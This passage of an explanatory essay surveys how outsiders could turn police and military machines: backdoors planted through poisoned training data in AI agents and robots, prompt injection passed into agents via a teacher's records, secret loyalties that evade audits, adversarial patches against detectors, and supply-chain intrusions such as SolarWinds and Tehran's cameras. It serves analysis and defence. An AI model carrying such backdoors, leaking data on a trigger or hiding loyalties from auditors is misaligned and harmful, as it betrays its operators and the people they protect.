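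Making a model produce gibberish is also far from making a weapon work for an outsider. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a model straight out of pretraining. An enforcement machine that produced it would only fail to do its job, and its operator would quickly notice and call a technician. To act for an outsider, a machine has to take purposeful actions that suit its situation. The backdoor also has to survive post-training, when developers turn a pretrained model into a useful product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would, and they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor.

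### Three ways into an agent's training

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on backdoors in two agents, one that handles customer service for a shop and another that browses the web. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent sent private information to an attacker's server and then carried on with its job, much as a guard who informs for outsiders keeps doing his regular work.

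They tried three points of entry:

- The attacker supplies some of the examples that a developer uses for fine-tuning.
- The attacker publishes a model that already contains the backdoor. A developer downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data.
- The attacker touches neither the model nor the data. Developers often let a strong "teacher" agent perform many tasks and then train a cheaper agent on the records. The attacker hides a hostile instruction in a web page or tool that the teacher uses. The teacher obeys it, and the record of what it did becomes a lesson for the cheaper agent.

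All three worked. The table gives the share of test tasks in which the agent leaked data when the trigger was present:

| Point of entry | Customer-service agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | 97% | 99% |
| Downloaded model, after clean fine-tuning | over 90% | 100% |
| Teacher's surroundings | 100% | 92% |

The attack in the first row required 100 poisoned examples for the customer-service agent and 454 for the web agent. As with gibberish, success depended on passing a threshold. For the customer-service agent, 40 examples had no effect, and 80 produced leaks in only 1 percent of tasks.

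The third point of entry makes the effects of prompt injection persist. Training on the teacher's records raised the success rate of the same hostile text from 17 to 100 percent on the customer-service agent and from 41 to 92 percent on the web agent.

The poisoning did not show in the agents' ordinary performance. Agents trained on poisoned examples completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean ones, and far more than before fine-tuning. In the teacher experiment, the customer-service agent's completion rate rose from 23 to 44 percent, so a buyer would have seen an improved product. These agents were weak, and the web agent completed only 16 percent of its tasks, but a larger model was no safer. With 200 poisoned examples in its training data, a 32-billion-parameter model leaked data almost every time.

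The second row of the table shows that the web agent kept its backdoor even after Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned it on a clean version of the data they had originally poisoned. This was a hard test, however, because they started with models trained on data in which a quarter or a half of the examples were poisoned. A lightly poisoned model might lose its backdoor more easily.

They also applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to an agent whose training data contained 5 percent poisoned examples. Over three rounds, its success at ordinary tasks rose from 35 to 45 percent, while the leak rate stayed above 99 percent. The reward depended only on completing the task, which an agent can do while leaking a customer's address.

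Making an agent do something unrelated to its job was harder to hide. When the trigger was supposed to send the web agent to an attacker's website, the agent went there 69 percent of the time but completed only 5 percent of its tasks. An outsider who wants information can therefore leave the machine working normally for months, but one who wants it to stop doing its job should expect the owner to notice, though perhaps too late.

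### Backdoors that begin in public text

*Malice in Agentland* left open whether someone who can only put text on the web could make an agent act. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed that this is possible, at least in small models. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to train the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

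When the trigger appeared, an affected agent issued a command that fetched and ran a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can change that program at any time, so one memorised command could give continuing control over the computer. An agent with no outside connection could not fetch the program.

Hu and colleagues compared a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, with ordinary text that turns up in the victim's own requests. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the command:

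| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13% | 2% |
| 1.7 billion | 52% | 4% |
| 4 billion | 93% | 11% |

The attack became more effective as the models grew. Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but those are far larger than anything they could afford to train. Allowing 32 attempts also makes the attack look more reliable than it would be for an outsider who needs a machine to act once, at a particular moment.

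Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of general ability.

A share of 0.1 percent meant roughly half a million documents. With 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 percent in the same test with the full half million. This was a single run, and Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective ordinary trigger with the smaller number. Still, 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish but far too few to make it reliably perform an action.

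### Does clean data help?

Clean training does sometimes disable a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one that made a model comply with harmful requests. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, switched it off. This may have worked because the preference examples concerned harmful requests, which the backdoor affected, whereas the clean training in *Malice in Agentland* rewarded completing a shop's tasks, which had nothing to do with leaks. If so, an owner who does not know what a backdoor does may choose clean training that does not affect it.

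Adding clean data can make poisoned data work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. A copy fine-tuned on these lists plus 100,000 written for other users without the German instruction answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

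They suggest this happens because the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Number lists and the name Michael always appear together in them, so the model can learn to link the German influence to either one. It mostly links it to the lists, which make up far more of each example. The clean examples contain number lists without the German influence, which makes the name a better predictor of it, and the name can also appear in ordinary conversation.

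Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. Let *P* be the number of poisoned examples and *N* the number of clean examples of the same kind. Training also tends to keep a model close to its original behaviour. This works as if there were *a* extra clean examples containing only the task and *c* containing only the trigger, with *c* much larger than *a*. The share of the hidden behaviour that the trigger then brings out is

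1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *N*))

With the values they chose for illustration, *P* = 5,000, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the share is 3 percent without clean data, 63 percent with 5,000 clean examples and 76 percent with 100,000. Most of the increase comes from the last term, which falls from 30 to almost nothing as *N* grows. The formula doesn't capture everything they observed. For example, one model learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

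The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Researchers labelled 500 handwritten digits as sevens and marked each with a white patch. After training on these, the classifier misread other kinds of digit as sevens 10 percent of the time when they carried the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data raised that rate to 61 percent.

A government could therefore train a test model on a contractor's data alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing that data with its own. This requires the clean data to resemble the poisoned data, and unrelated examples had little or no effect in most of the experiments. Apart from the image classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, and only in fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether large models behave the same way.

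### What a police or military backdoor would need

An outsider who wants to turn armed or police machines has to get harmful material into their training data. Armies can keep their own images and recordings secret, so an outsider can't simply post documents on the web. But armies don't produce all their data themselves. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, writes in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025) that the United States relies on open, commercial and foreign data for some military purposes. Conti thinks bribing or persuading an engineer on the other side would give the best chance of success, though it is also the hardest and riskiest method.

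The trigger must also be rare enough to escape testing, yet a camera in the field must still recognise it at a distance, in poor light or partly hidden. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from robots. The researchers trained robot models on demonstrations, 1 percent of which were poisoned. In simulations, adding an object to the scene made the robots complete the attacker's task instead of their own 78 percent of the time on average, and the method also redirected a real robot. Huang and colleagues consider this much harder than disrupting a robot, because the backdoor has to keep control through every step of a task. It is also easier to stop people doing their jobs than to make them do someone else's. The attacker in this experiment controlled the training process as well as some of the data, as a dishonest supplier would be more likely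 to do than a stranger.

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) reports up to ten successes in ten trials with common workshop objects as triggers, while the arms' normal work was unaffected. Such an attack is easier in a workshop than on a battlefield, because the object is close to the arm and the light is steady. But somebody may put a common object in view by accident and reveal the backdoor before the attacker intends.

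Finally, the model needs the authority to do what the outsider wants. Boisvert and colleagues note that their agents could take only actions the surrounding software accepted, so teaching an agent a forbidden command would have been useless. A model that labels vehicles cannot fire a missile, but it can mislabel an enemy tank as a truck. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what agents may do, checking commands before they run, and asking a person to confirm dangerous ones.

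Human confirmation works better against harmful actions than against omissions. An officer can refuse if a backdoored targeting system proposes an attack on its own side's column. But if the Dubai patrol vehicle fails to recognise a wanted man, it sends no alert, and the operations room has nothing to check. An outsider who only needs enforcers to stand aside can therefore succeed by compromising a machine that has very little authority.

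An ordinary backdoor is also inflexible, because the outsider has to decide years ahead what the machine should do and what will trigger it. A secretly loyal machine, in the sense used by Davidson and colleagues, could adapt to events. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors failed to detect a limited form of such loyalty in models trained to have it when they could only question the models from outside and did not know whom the models served.

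Having to act early creates problems for the attacker too. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the legal scholar Samuel White says poisoning happens mainly in peacetime, because it has to be done before anyone uses the system in a conflict. He adds that the harm can spread to hospitals or aid agencies, because civilian and military systems often share data, and that it may be impossible to remove completely. An outsider who poisons a widely used public model might even put the backdoor into its own government's software.

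### Has it happened?

There appears to be no publicly known case of anyone compromising a police or military model by poisoning its training data. Hershkovitz describes four prominent cases of poisoning, none involving such a model. In one, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages in 2016. In another, the Russian-linked Pravda Network places manipulated material in sources such as Wikipedia, from which language models may learn. The other two were research demonstrations. One used Wikipedia and a public image collection, and the other used a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

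The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exists. A backdoor produces no incident to report until it is triggered, and even then the result may look like an ordinary error. A government that discovered one would have reasons to keep quiet, because announcing it would show the attacker what it had found and might make its own officers distrust their equipment. Some people in uniform want to use the method. Conti argues that the United States should covertly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia, though even he claims only that corrupted data would make their systems more likely to misidentify American equipment.

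## Deceiving cameras and targeting systems in the field

An outsider who cannot get at a machine's training data can still deceive its sensors with adversarial inputs, which work even on models nobody has tampered with. These attacks mostly make a machine miss or mislabel something, whereas prompt injection hides a command in the machine's input.

### Crossing the decision boundary

Suppose a camera's software adds up the brightness of every pixel, each multiplied by a weight, and reports a person when the total is above zero. Images that score exactly zero lie on the model's decision boundary. An attacker wants a small change that pushes an image across it. The usual way to write the problem is

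maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

Here *x* is the image, *f* the model, *y* the correct answer and *L* a measure of the model's error. The attacker chooses the change *δ*, and *ε* is the most that any one pixel may change.

For example, an image might have 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The image scores 1.5, so the camera detects a person. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.02, which most people would not notice. He darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2, to −0.5, and the camera detects nobody. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02.

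When the changes to an image are small, real models behave enough like simple sums for the method to work. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) credits this explanation to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which way to change each pixel. Without a copy, he can design the change on a similar model and hope it works on the real one, or query the real one repeatedly. Kaznacheev and colleagues needed about 10,000 queries. At ten a second, the default limit they report for paying users of Microsoft's face service, that would take about 17 minutes.

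An attacker can't adjust every pixel of a street scene, so physical attacks usually change a few pixels a lot. In the example, a patch covering 400 pixels that changes each one by 0.5 in the right direction also lowers the score by 2. A person can easily see such a patch.

### What the physical world adds

An outsider who has hacked the camera network could edit the images directly, but anyone else has to print a pattern and get it in front of the lens. That pattern must work in images its designer has never seen. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore designed the patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* to lower a detector's average confidence over many pictures of people, with random changes in brightness, size and angle.

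Distance still weakens patches, because a patch twice as far away fills a quarter as many pixels and its detail blurs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's precision recovered from 60 to 85 percent as the camera moved from right beside a printed patch to nine metres away. Brighter light also helped the detector. Movement weakens patches too. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), patches worn by real people only partly suppressed detection as the wearers turned and moved.

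Adding a second kind of sensor makes the attacker's job harder. A printed pattern that works against an ordinary camera may not work against a thermal one, and radar does not detect colour. An operator watching the video would notice a man with a garish square on his chest, but one who relies on alerts would miss him, just as he would miss someone a backdoored camera failed to flag.

### Tests on people, faces and vehicles

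Specially designed patterns can fool some person detectors in real surroundings. *UV-Attack* (2025) reports success rates of 84 percent in a hallway, 83 percent on a lawn and 80 percent in a library, against the same model used to design the pattern. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed from a moving car as it approached a person with a patterned A4 sheet on the chest. Once the car was within four metres, a small, fast detector missed the person for more than two seconds. With a blank sheet, the detector's confidence stayed above 90 percent.

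Yan and colleagues tested their 24-centimetre patches at 0.5 to 1.5 metres, which are short distances for surveillance, and described 1.5 metres as far-range.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares two ways to deceive detectors on aircraft and drones, a large patch on a car's roof and patterned strips on the ground around it. The strips worked better on digital images, but the roof patch worked better outdoors, probably because it stays aligned with the car as it moves. Woo and Lee credit the table of outdoor results to a 2022 study, so these measurements may be older than the paper. The attackers also had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, which is old.

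The table shows digital and physical results side by side. For vehicles and objects, it gives the drop in the detector's confidence, not the share of targets missed. For faces, it gives the share of attempts or video frames in which recognition failed.

| Target and source | Digital images | Printed and filmed |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, roof patch (Woo and Lee) | 73% | 66–80% from 40 m; 25–79% from 60 m |
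| Cars, ground strips (Woo and Lee) | 86% | 25–57% from 40 m |
| Objects, YOLOv3 (*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025)) | 43% | 8% |
| Objects, Faster R-CNN (same study) | 21% | 5% |
| Faces, ArcFace (Kaznacheev and colleagues) | 80.7% | 65.5% outdoors |
| Faces, FaceNet (Kaznacheev and colleagues) | 86.4% | 96.0% outdoors |

Printing sometimes ruins an attack and sometimes barely affects it. The rise for FaceNet is odd, but it may come partly from the use of different measures. The digital figure counts pairs of photographs that no longer match, while the outdoor figure counts misidentified frames in videos of ten people. FaceNet also seems easily disturbed by anything that covers the forehead, since a plain grey rectangle fooled it 16 percent of the time on digital images.

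The share of frames in which a patch works overstates how well it protects the wearer. A man who walks past a camera for two seconds appears in about 50 frames. If the system has a 96 percent chance of misidentifying him in each frame, independently of the rest, the chance that it misidentifies him in all 50 is only 13 percent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real chance is probably higher. But a police force that raises an alert on a single good match will still catch many people whose patches work most of the time. Waiting for several matches would reduce false alarms but make the patch more useful.

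Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face-recognition camera, closer to what a police force might buy, without being able to inspect its software. Five volunteers each held a smartphone near their mouth, showing a pattern computed for their own face. Three earlier methods of computing the pattern stopped the camera from identifying them correctly in 24 to 28 percent of trials, and two versions of the paper's new method did so in 48 and 56 percent. A blank screen or a random pattern did not fool the camera.

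*Ghost Attack* (2026) adapts Pepper's ghost, a Victorian stage illusion that uses glass to make a reflected image appear in front of an audience. The attack puts such an image between the face and the camera, and it fooled five open-source face recognition models. It might be practical for someone at an unattended border gate, but is unlikely to be for someone crossing a public square.

### Decoys in Ukraine

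Armies were deceiving each other's observers long before machine learning. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers, and that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them within a few weeks. Russian drones had filmed the decoys and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea. In the public account, the decoys fooled people looking at drone video, and software played no known part.

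Russia's use of car tyres is more likely to be a case of deceiving machines. In 2023 satellite images showed tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. The following year Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of the US military command for the Middle East, said that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. This supports the idea that the tyres could confuse software, but it doesn't show that any weapon missed because of them. Some officials thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones, steered by human pilots using video, hit aircraft with tyres on their wings at Russian bomber bases.

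Decoys avoid some of the problems of printed patches. A full-sized wooden replica of a launcher looks real from most angles and in most light, and its builder doesn't need to know which image-recognition model the enemy uses. Heaters and metal reflectors can also give it realistic thermal and radar signatures.

### SABER's field exercises

DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called SABER to find out how well attacks on AI work against military machines. The programme's page, *SABER*, states that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Researchers had mostly tested them in simulations or in settings far more controlled than a battlefield.

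DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), sets out two nine-month exercises. In one, attackers try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. The vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distance with a laser. In the other exercise, attackers try to make drones, which will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras, fail at missions such as reconnaissance and strikes. The attackers can use printed patterns, hacking or electronic warfare, but they receive no passwords or model files in advance. The attack has to work through the AI, so seizing the steering directly doesn't count.

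DARPA scores the attackers with the formula

1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

where *P* is the machine's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the *θ* terms are weights. Suppose the weights are one third each. A quick, cheap attack that halves performance (*P* = 0.5, *T* = *C* = 0.2) scores 3.3. A slow, expensive one that cuts performance by four-fifths (*P* = 0.2, *T* = *C* = 0.8) scores only 1.7. DARPA wants the score to rise 40 percent above its starting level by the ninth month of each exercise.

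According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the attackers' score depends on degrading both the machine and the decisions of a person overseeing it. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

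No results from the exercises appear to be public as of early December 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a contract awarded to the arms maker BAE Systems on 1 February 2026, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract in May. If the 24-month schedule began in February, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise ends in November 2027. Much of the work is secret, and the researchers need DARPA's approval to publish, so even a major success might not be made public.

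### Blinding a machine and redirecting it

Most of these attacks can only stop a machine from detecting what is there, not direct it to a target. A patch that hides a person has to push only one detection score below a threshold. Sending an armed drone to a chosen target is harder, because the patch would have to make the drone recognise the wrong object, locate it correctly and keep doing both as the view changes. SABER's exercises also measure how far attackers can slow a machine or make it fail, not whether they can choose its target.

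Face recognition offers some evidence of redirection. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes dodging, where the system fails to recognise someone, from impersonation, where it mistakes him for someone else. Impersonation can redirect a system by, for example, making a lock open for an impostor. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes masks designed for impersonation that researchers tested on commercial platforms, and reports that three-dimensional face designs beat two access-control systems. But the survey regards transfer to unknown commercial systems as a central difficulty.

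A patterned umbrella can also draw a drone closer. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used one against drones that automatically follow a person, a type some American police departments use. Such a drone judges distance by the size of the box its software draws around the person. Suppose the box is 100 pixels tall at ten metres. If the umbrella makes the software draw a box half as tall, the drone flies forward until the box is 100 pixels tall again, at five metres. The best patterns contain smaller and smaller shapes, so the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches.

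For safety, Xie and colleagues carried a drone towards the umbrella by hand, moving it as its tracking software directed. It always came within nine metres, the range of a net gun, but some trials had started closer than that. In a stricter test, which required the drone to come within half a metre, the nested patterns succeeded every time against the two tracking models they were made for, while the simpler patterns never did. The researchers then flew three commercial drones whose software they did not know, and in their demonstrations the drones were captured or crashed.

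In these tests the drone moved towards the person it was already following. A protester could capture a police drone this way, but could not send an armed one against a police station. None of the tests described here used a pattern to make a weapon attack a target the outsider chose. The wooden launchers in Ukraine drew missiles to places the Ukrainians had picked, but apparently by deceiving people.

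### Compared with a guard who looks away

A bribed guard knows whom to let through. He can allow for rain, a late arrival or an extra passenger, and he can warn the intruder if his supervisor turns up. An intruder who relies on a patch to fool a camera gets no such help, and may find out that it has failed only when the police arrive. At the best success rate against the commercial camera, 56 percent, he would have an 18 percent chance of getting past three such cameras if each result were independent.

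Deceiving a camera avoids the risk that a guard will report the bribe or blackmail the intruder later. The outsider also doesn't have to find a guard with debts, and can rehearse at home on a camera of the same make. A printed pattern may fool many cameras that run the same model, whereas each guard needs his own bribe. But every intruder has to carry the pattern, and the cameras keep working normally for everyone else.

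The owner can also improve the cameras. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, two defences removed the effect of a printed patch, although another sometimes mistook people for patches. Attackers adapt in turn. When Xie and colleagues redesigned their umbrella to evade one alarm system, the share of attacks the system caught fell from 61 to 3 percent.

A building with both a guard and a camera is harder to enter using a patch. A patch conspicuous enough to fool the camera may also attract the guard's attention, so the intruder may have to bribe him as well.

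## Hijacked devices and software updates

A printed patch fools only the cameras that see it. An outsider who breaks into a camera network, or the server that updates its software, can affect all the cameras at once and may keep that access for years.

### How an update reaches a fleet

Suppose a manufacturer sends new software to 10,000 police cameras. The update goes through six steps, and an attacker can gain something different at each one.

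| Step | What control of it gives an attacker | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers write the code | A chance to slip in a flaw or a hidden function | Colleagues review each change |
| A build server turns the code into a finished program | A program that differs from the code the reviewers read | A second server builds the same code, and the maker compares the results |
| The maker signs the program | Approval for any program at all | Locked hardware holds the secret key, and several people must agree to use it |
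| Servers distribute the program | The power to withhold a repair, or to send an old signed version with a known flaw | Cameras check expiry dates and version numbers |
| Each camera checks the signature | A camera that accepts anything | The checking program sits in memory that nobody can rewrite |
| The camera installs the program | Whatever the program is allowed to do | The camera limits what programs can do, and the maker updates a few cameras first |

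The signature check detects only changes made after signing, such as a swapped file on the distribution server. If an intruder changes the program before signing, the maker signs the malicious version and every camera accepts it.

The build step is especially exposed because programmers review source code but rarely inspect the machine code that the build server makes from it, which is very hard to read. Comparing the output of two servers helps because an intruder has to get into both to hide a change. If he has a 5 percent chance of getting into each, independently, his chance of getting into both is 0.25 percent. That chance is much higher if the servers share a flaw or an administrator.

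Updating a few cameras first protects the rest only if any problem appears before they are updated too. If the maker updates 100 of its 10,000 cameras and watches them for a week before updating the others, a program that misbehaves on the first day harms only those 100, but one that stays inactive for two weeks gets into all 10,000.

### SolarWinds, 2020

The best-known attack on the build step used a delay of that kind. SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Intruders, later identified by the US government as Russia's foreign intelligence service, put a program on the company's build server. Whenever the server began building Orion, the program swapped one source file for the intruders' version, then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the result, so the intruders did not need to steal the signing key or bribe anyone who held it.

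From March 2020, up to 18,000 customers installed the signed updates. The backdoor stayed idle for up to two weeks before contacting the intruders. They then went further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, less than 1 percent of the customers who may have had the backdoor. Each further break-in risked exposing the operation, so the intruders had reason to be selective. The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools.

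The intruders used SolarWinds to spy on office networks, and they are not known to have operated any police or military machines. But a fleet of cameras that installs any update signed by its manufacturer would also have installed a malicious update with that signature.

### Two attacks on drone software

In July 2025 hackers broke into the servers that distribute "1001", software that Russian forces use to adapt small commercial drones for the war in Ukraine. A volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front develops the software, which removes the height and distance limits that the Chinese company DJI sets on its drones and makes the drones harder to detect.

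The group doesn't release 1001 publicly. Shakirov explains in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that more than 400 service centres install it from special laptops, called terminals, which apparently receive new versions from the group's servers. The hackers displayed a false message on the terminals and then shut down the servers. The group told the centres to disconnect their terminals, so the centres couldn't convert more drones.

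The developers said the firmware was intact. According to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, they called the risk of a backdoor "extremely low". Shakirov reports that they later checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. Nobody outside the group appears to have confirmed this, and the developers had good reason to reassure the soldiers who rely on their work.

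The figures for how many drones run 1001 also come from its promoters. They claimed 100,000 in August 2024, about 200,000 in March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. The military analyst Sam Bendett has questioned such figures, but Shakirov finds them plausible because they amount to only one or two drones a day at each centre.

At the spring rate of about 560 a day, a five-day stoppage would have delayed about 2,800 conversions, roughly 1 percent of the claimed total. The real stoppage may have been shorter or longer. The Record later wrote that the attack had disabled the systems "briefly". As far as anyone has reported, drones that already had the firmware kept working.

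Attackers exaggerate too. After an earlier attack on servers for modified drone software, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russian troops had lost access to their drones, according to Kyiv Post. Shakirov describes an attack in February 2024 that appears to be the same one, but says only that users could not update their controllers.

In the autumn of 2026, a malicious software update reached servers belonging to the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026) summarises a report by the German magazine Der Spiegel that hackers had entered the networks of Quantum Systems, which makes reconnaissance drones for Ukraine and Germany. The hackers disguised malicious code as an update to Qbase, the program that plans the drones' flights. The code also spread to other customers' servers before an inspection found it, but it did not reach the drones.

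*Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the company's claim that there was "no risk". The Bundeswehr still grounded all its drones from the company as a precaution, so the hackers temporarily put a fleet out of action without controlling any of the drones. Public accounts do not establish whether the update carried a valid signature. If it did, the hackers had got past the main protection in the update chain.

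### Hezbollah's pagers, 2024

Update signing gives no protection if an outsider tampers with the device before the buyer receives it. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel was tracking its members' phones. Israeli operatives used shell companies to sell the group pagers and walkie-talkies with explosives inside, according to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*. The pagers exploded on 17 September 2024 and the walkie-talkies the next day. The blasts killed about 40 people, some of them children, and wounded more than 3,000.

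The pagers had delivered messages normally until then, so Hezbollah could not have discovered the explosives just by using the devices. The project took several years and, according to the Irish Times, cost $300 million.

A pager does not watch, guard or use force, so Israel had not turned an enforcer in the sense used here. But an intelligence service could also sell a government cameras or drones with a backdoor built in. A later software update might not remove a backdoor in the hardware.

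### Tehran's traffic cameras

Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in its capital in response to waves of protest. Some in the subway use face recognition to identify women without headscarves. Israel reportedly watched the city through the traffic cameras for years while the Iranian authorities continued to use them.

Iran had plenty of warning that its surveillance cameras could be hacked. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, traces the known break-ins back to 2021, when an exile group leaked footage of abuses in Tehran's Evin prison. In 2022 another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city. According to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel used Tehran's cameras to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council in June 2025, injuring the president.

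That September Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior lawmaker, said, "All the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel." In November Tehran councillor Mehdi Abbasi implicitly confirmed that images had gone abroad and called for Iranian-made cameras, according to Iran International's *Tehran city official confirms traffic-camera images were used by Israel* (2025).

Mehdi Chamran, the head of Tehran's city council, disagreed. On 24 February 2026, four days before the strike that killed Ali Khamenei, he said it was unlikely that Israel or the United States could see through the cameras, except when state television broadcast their footage. He said the city tested cameras before using them, according to Iran International's *US, Israel access to city cameras ‘unlikely,’ Tehran city council says* (2026). Such a test can miss a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and it cannot detect an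 intruder who breaks in later.

Three news organisations have described the operation using anonymous sources. The Financial Times account appeared in The Irish Times, and CNN's is Shalev and Diamond, in *Hacked traffic cameras and US intelligence*. The accounts overlap, but the sources do not all support the same claims:

| Claim | Financial Times | AP | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel hacked the cameras years ago | Two people familiar with the matter | One person briefed on the operation | An Israeli official |
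| It had nearly all the traffic cameras | The same two people | The same person | Not reported |
| The footage went to servers in Israel | The same two people | The same person | Not reported |
| One camera showed where people parked near the compound | One of the two | The person briefed and an intelligence official | Not reported |
| Software added addresses and routes to work | Reported without a named or described source | The person briefed | Not reported |

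The claim that Israel had nearly all the cameras therefore rests on three anonymous people at most, or two if the same person spoke to both organisations. Israeli officials also benefit from appearing to see everything. The Iranian complaints of 2025 make the basic story more credible, though an official who blames cameras may be protecting colleagues from suspicion of treason.

One camera was useful because it showed where bodyguards and drivers parked their own cars. Over months, Israel could use such details to work out each man's hours and whom he usually protected. When the guards of several leaders arrived at the same place, the leaders were probably there too. Khamenei's guards could have given him away by parking in their usual spots, even if they were entirely loyal.

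Israel combined the footage with much other intelligence. One of Shalev and Diamond's Israeli sources described a "target production machine" that took in images, intercepted calls and informers' reports, and produced a location as a 14-digit coordinate. A team of people then checked its recommendations. The Irish Times reported that on the day of the strike, the cameras and hacked phone networks indicated that the meeting was on schedule, but the CIA's human source gave firmer confirmation. It is therefore impossible to say whether the strike would have failed without the cameras.

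None of the three accounts explains how Israel got in. Russia's security chief, Alexander Bortnikov, blamed software "backdoors", by which he may have meant any secret way in rather than the kind activated by a trigger. Matt Brown, a security researcher, suspects that the cameras were on a private network. He told Scientific American that getting into such a network is the hard part, because cameras inside it often need no password. The researcher Paul Marrapese told Kang and Mednick that a single disloyal insider can open a network that isn't connected to the internet.

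If Brown is right, the shared network would have been enough to expose cameras of many ages and makes, even if they had no flaw in common. Iran created a similar weak point when it routed the country's internet traffic through central hubs so that it could cut off its citizens. Israel penetrated these hubs as well, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer. The hubs carried the messages of Iranian officials and their guards along with everyone else's.

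Hacked cameras also exposed other enforcers. During the protests of December 2025, Iran put up new cameras to monitor the crowds. Israel hacked the cameras in real time and learned who belonged to the Basij, a paramilitary force that helps suppress protests, according to a regional official cited in The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). When the Basij set up checkpoints in March, Israel could identify them from other cameras, number plates and drone footage, even though many of the men had stopped wearing their usual jackets.

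After Khamenei's death, Russia shut down parts of a special camera system that protects President Vladimir Putin. Engineers searched it for links to the internet before turning it back on. As with the grounded German drones, fear that the machines might be compromised was enough to take them out of service, at least for a time.

### What outsiders have achieved in real conflicts

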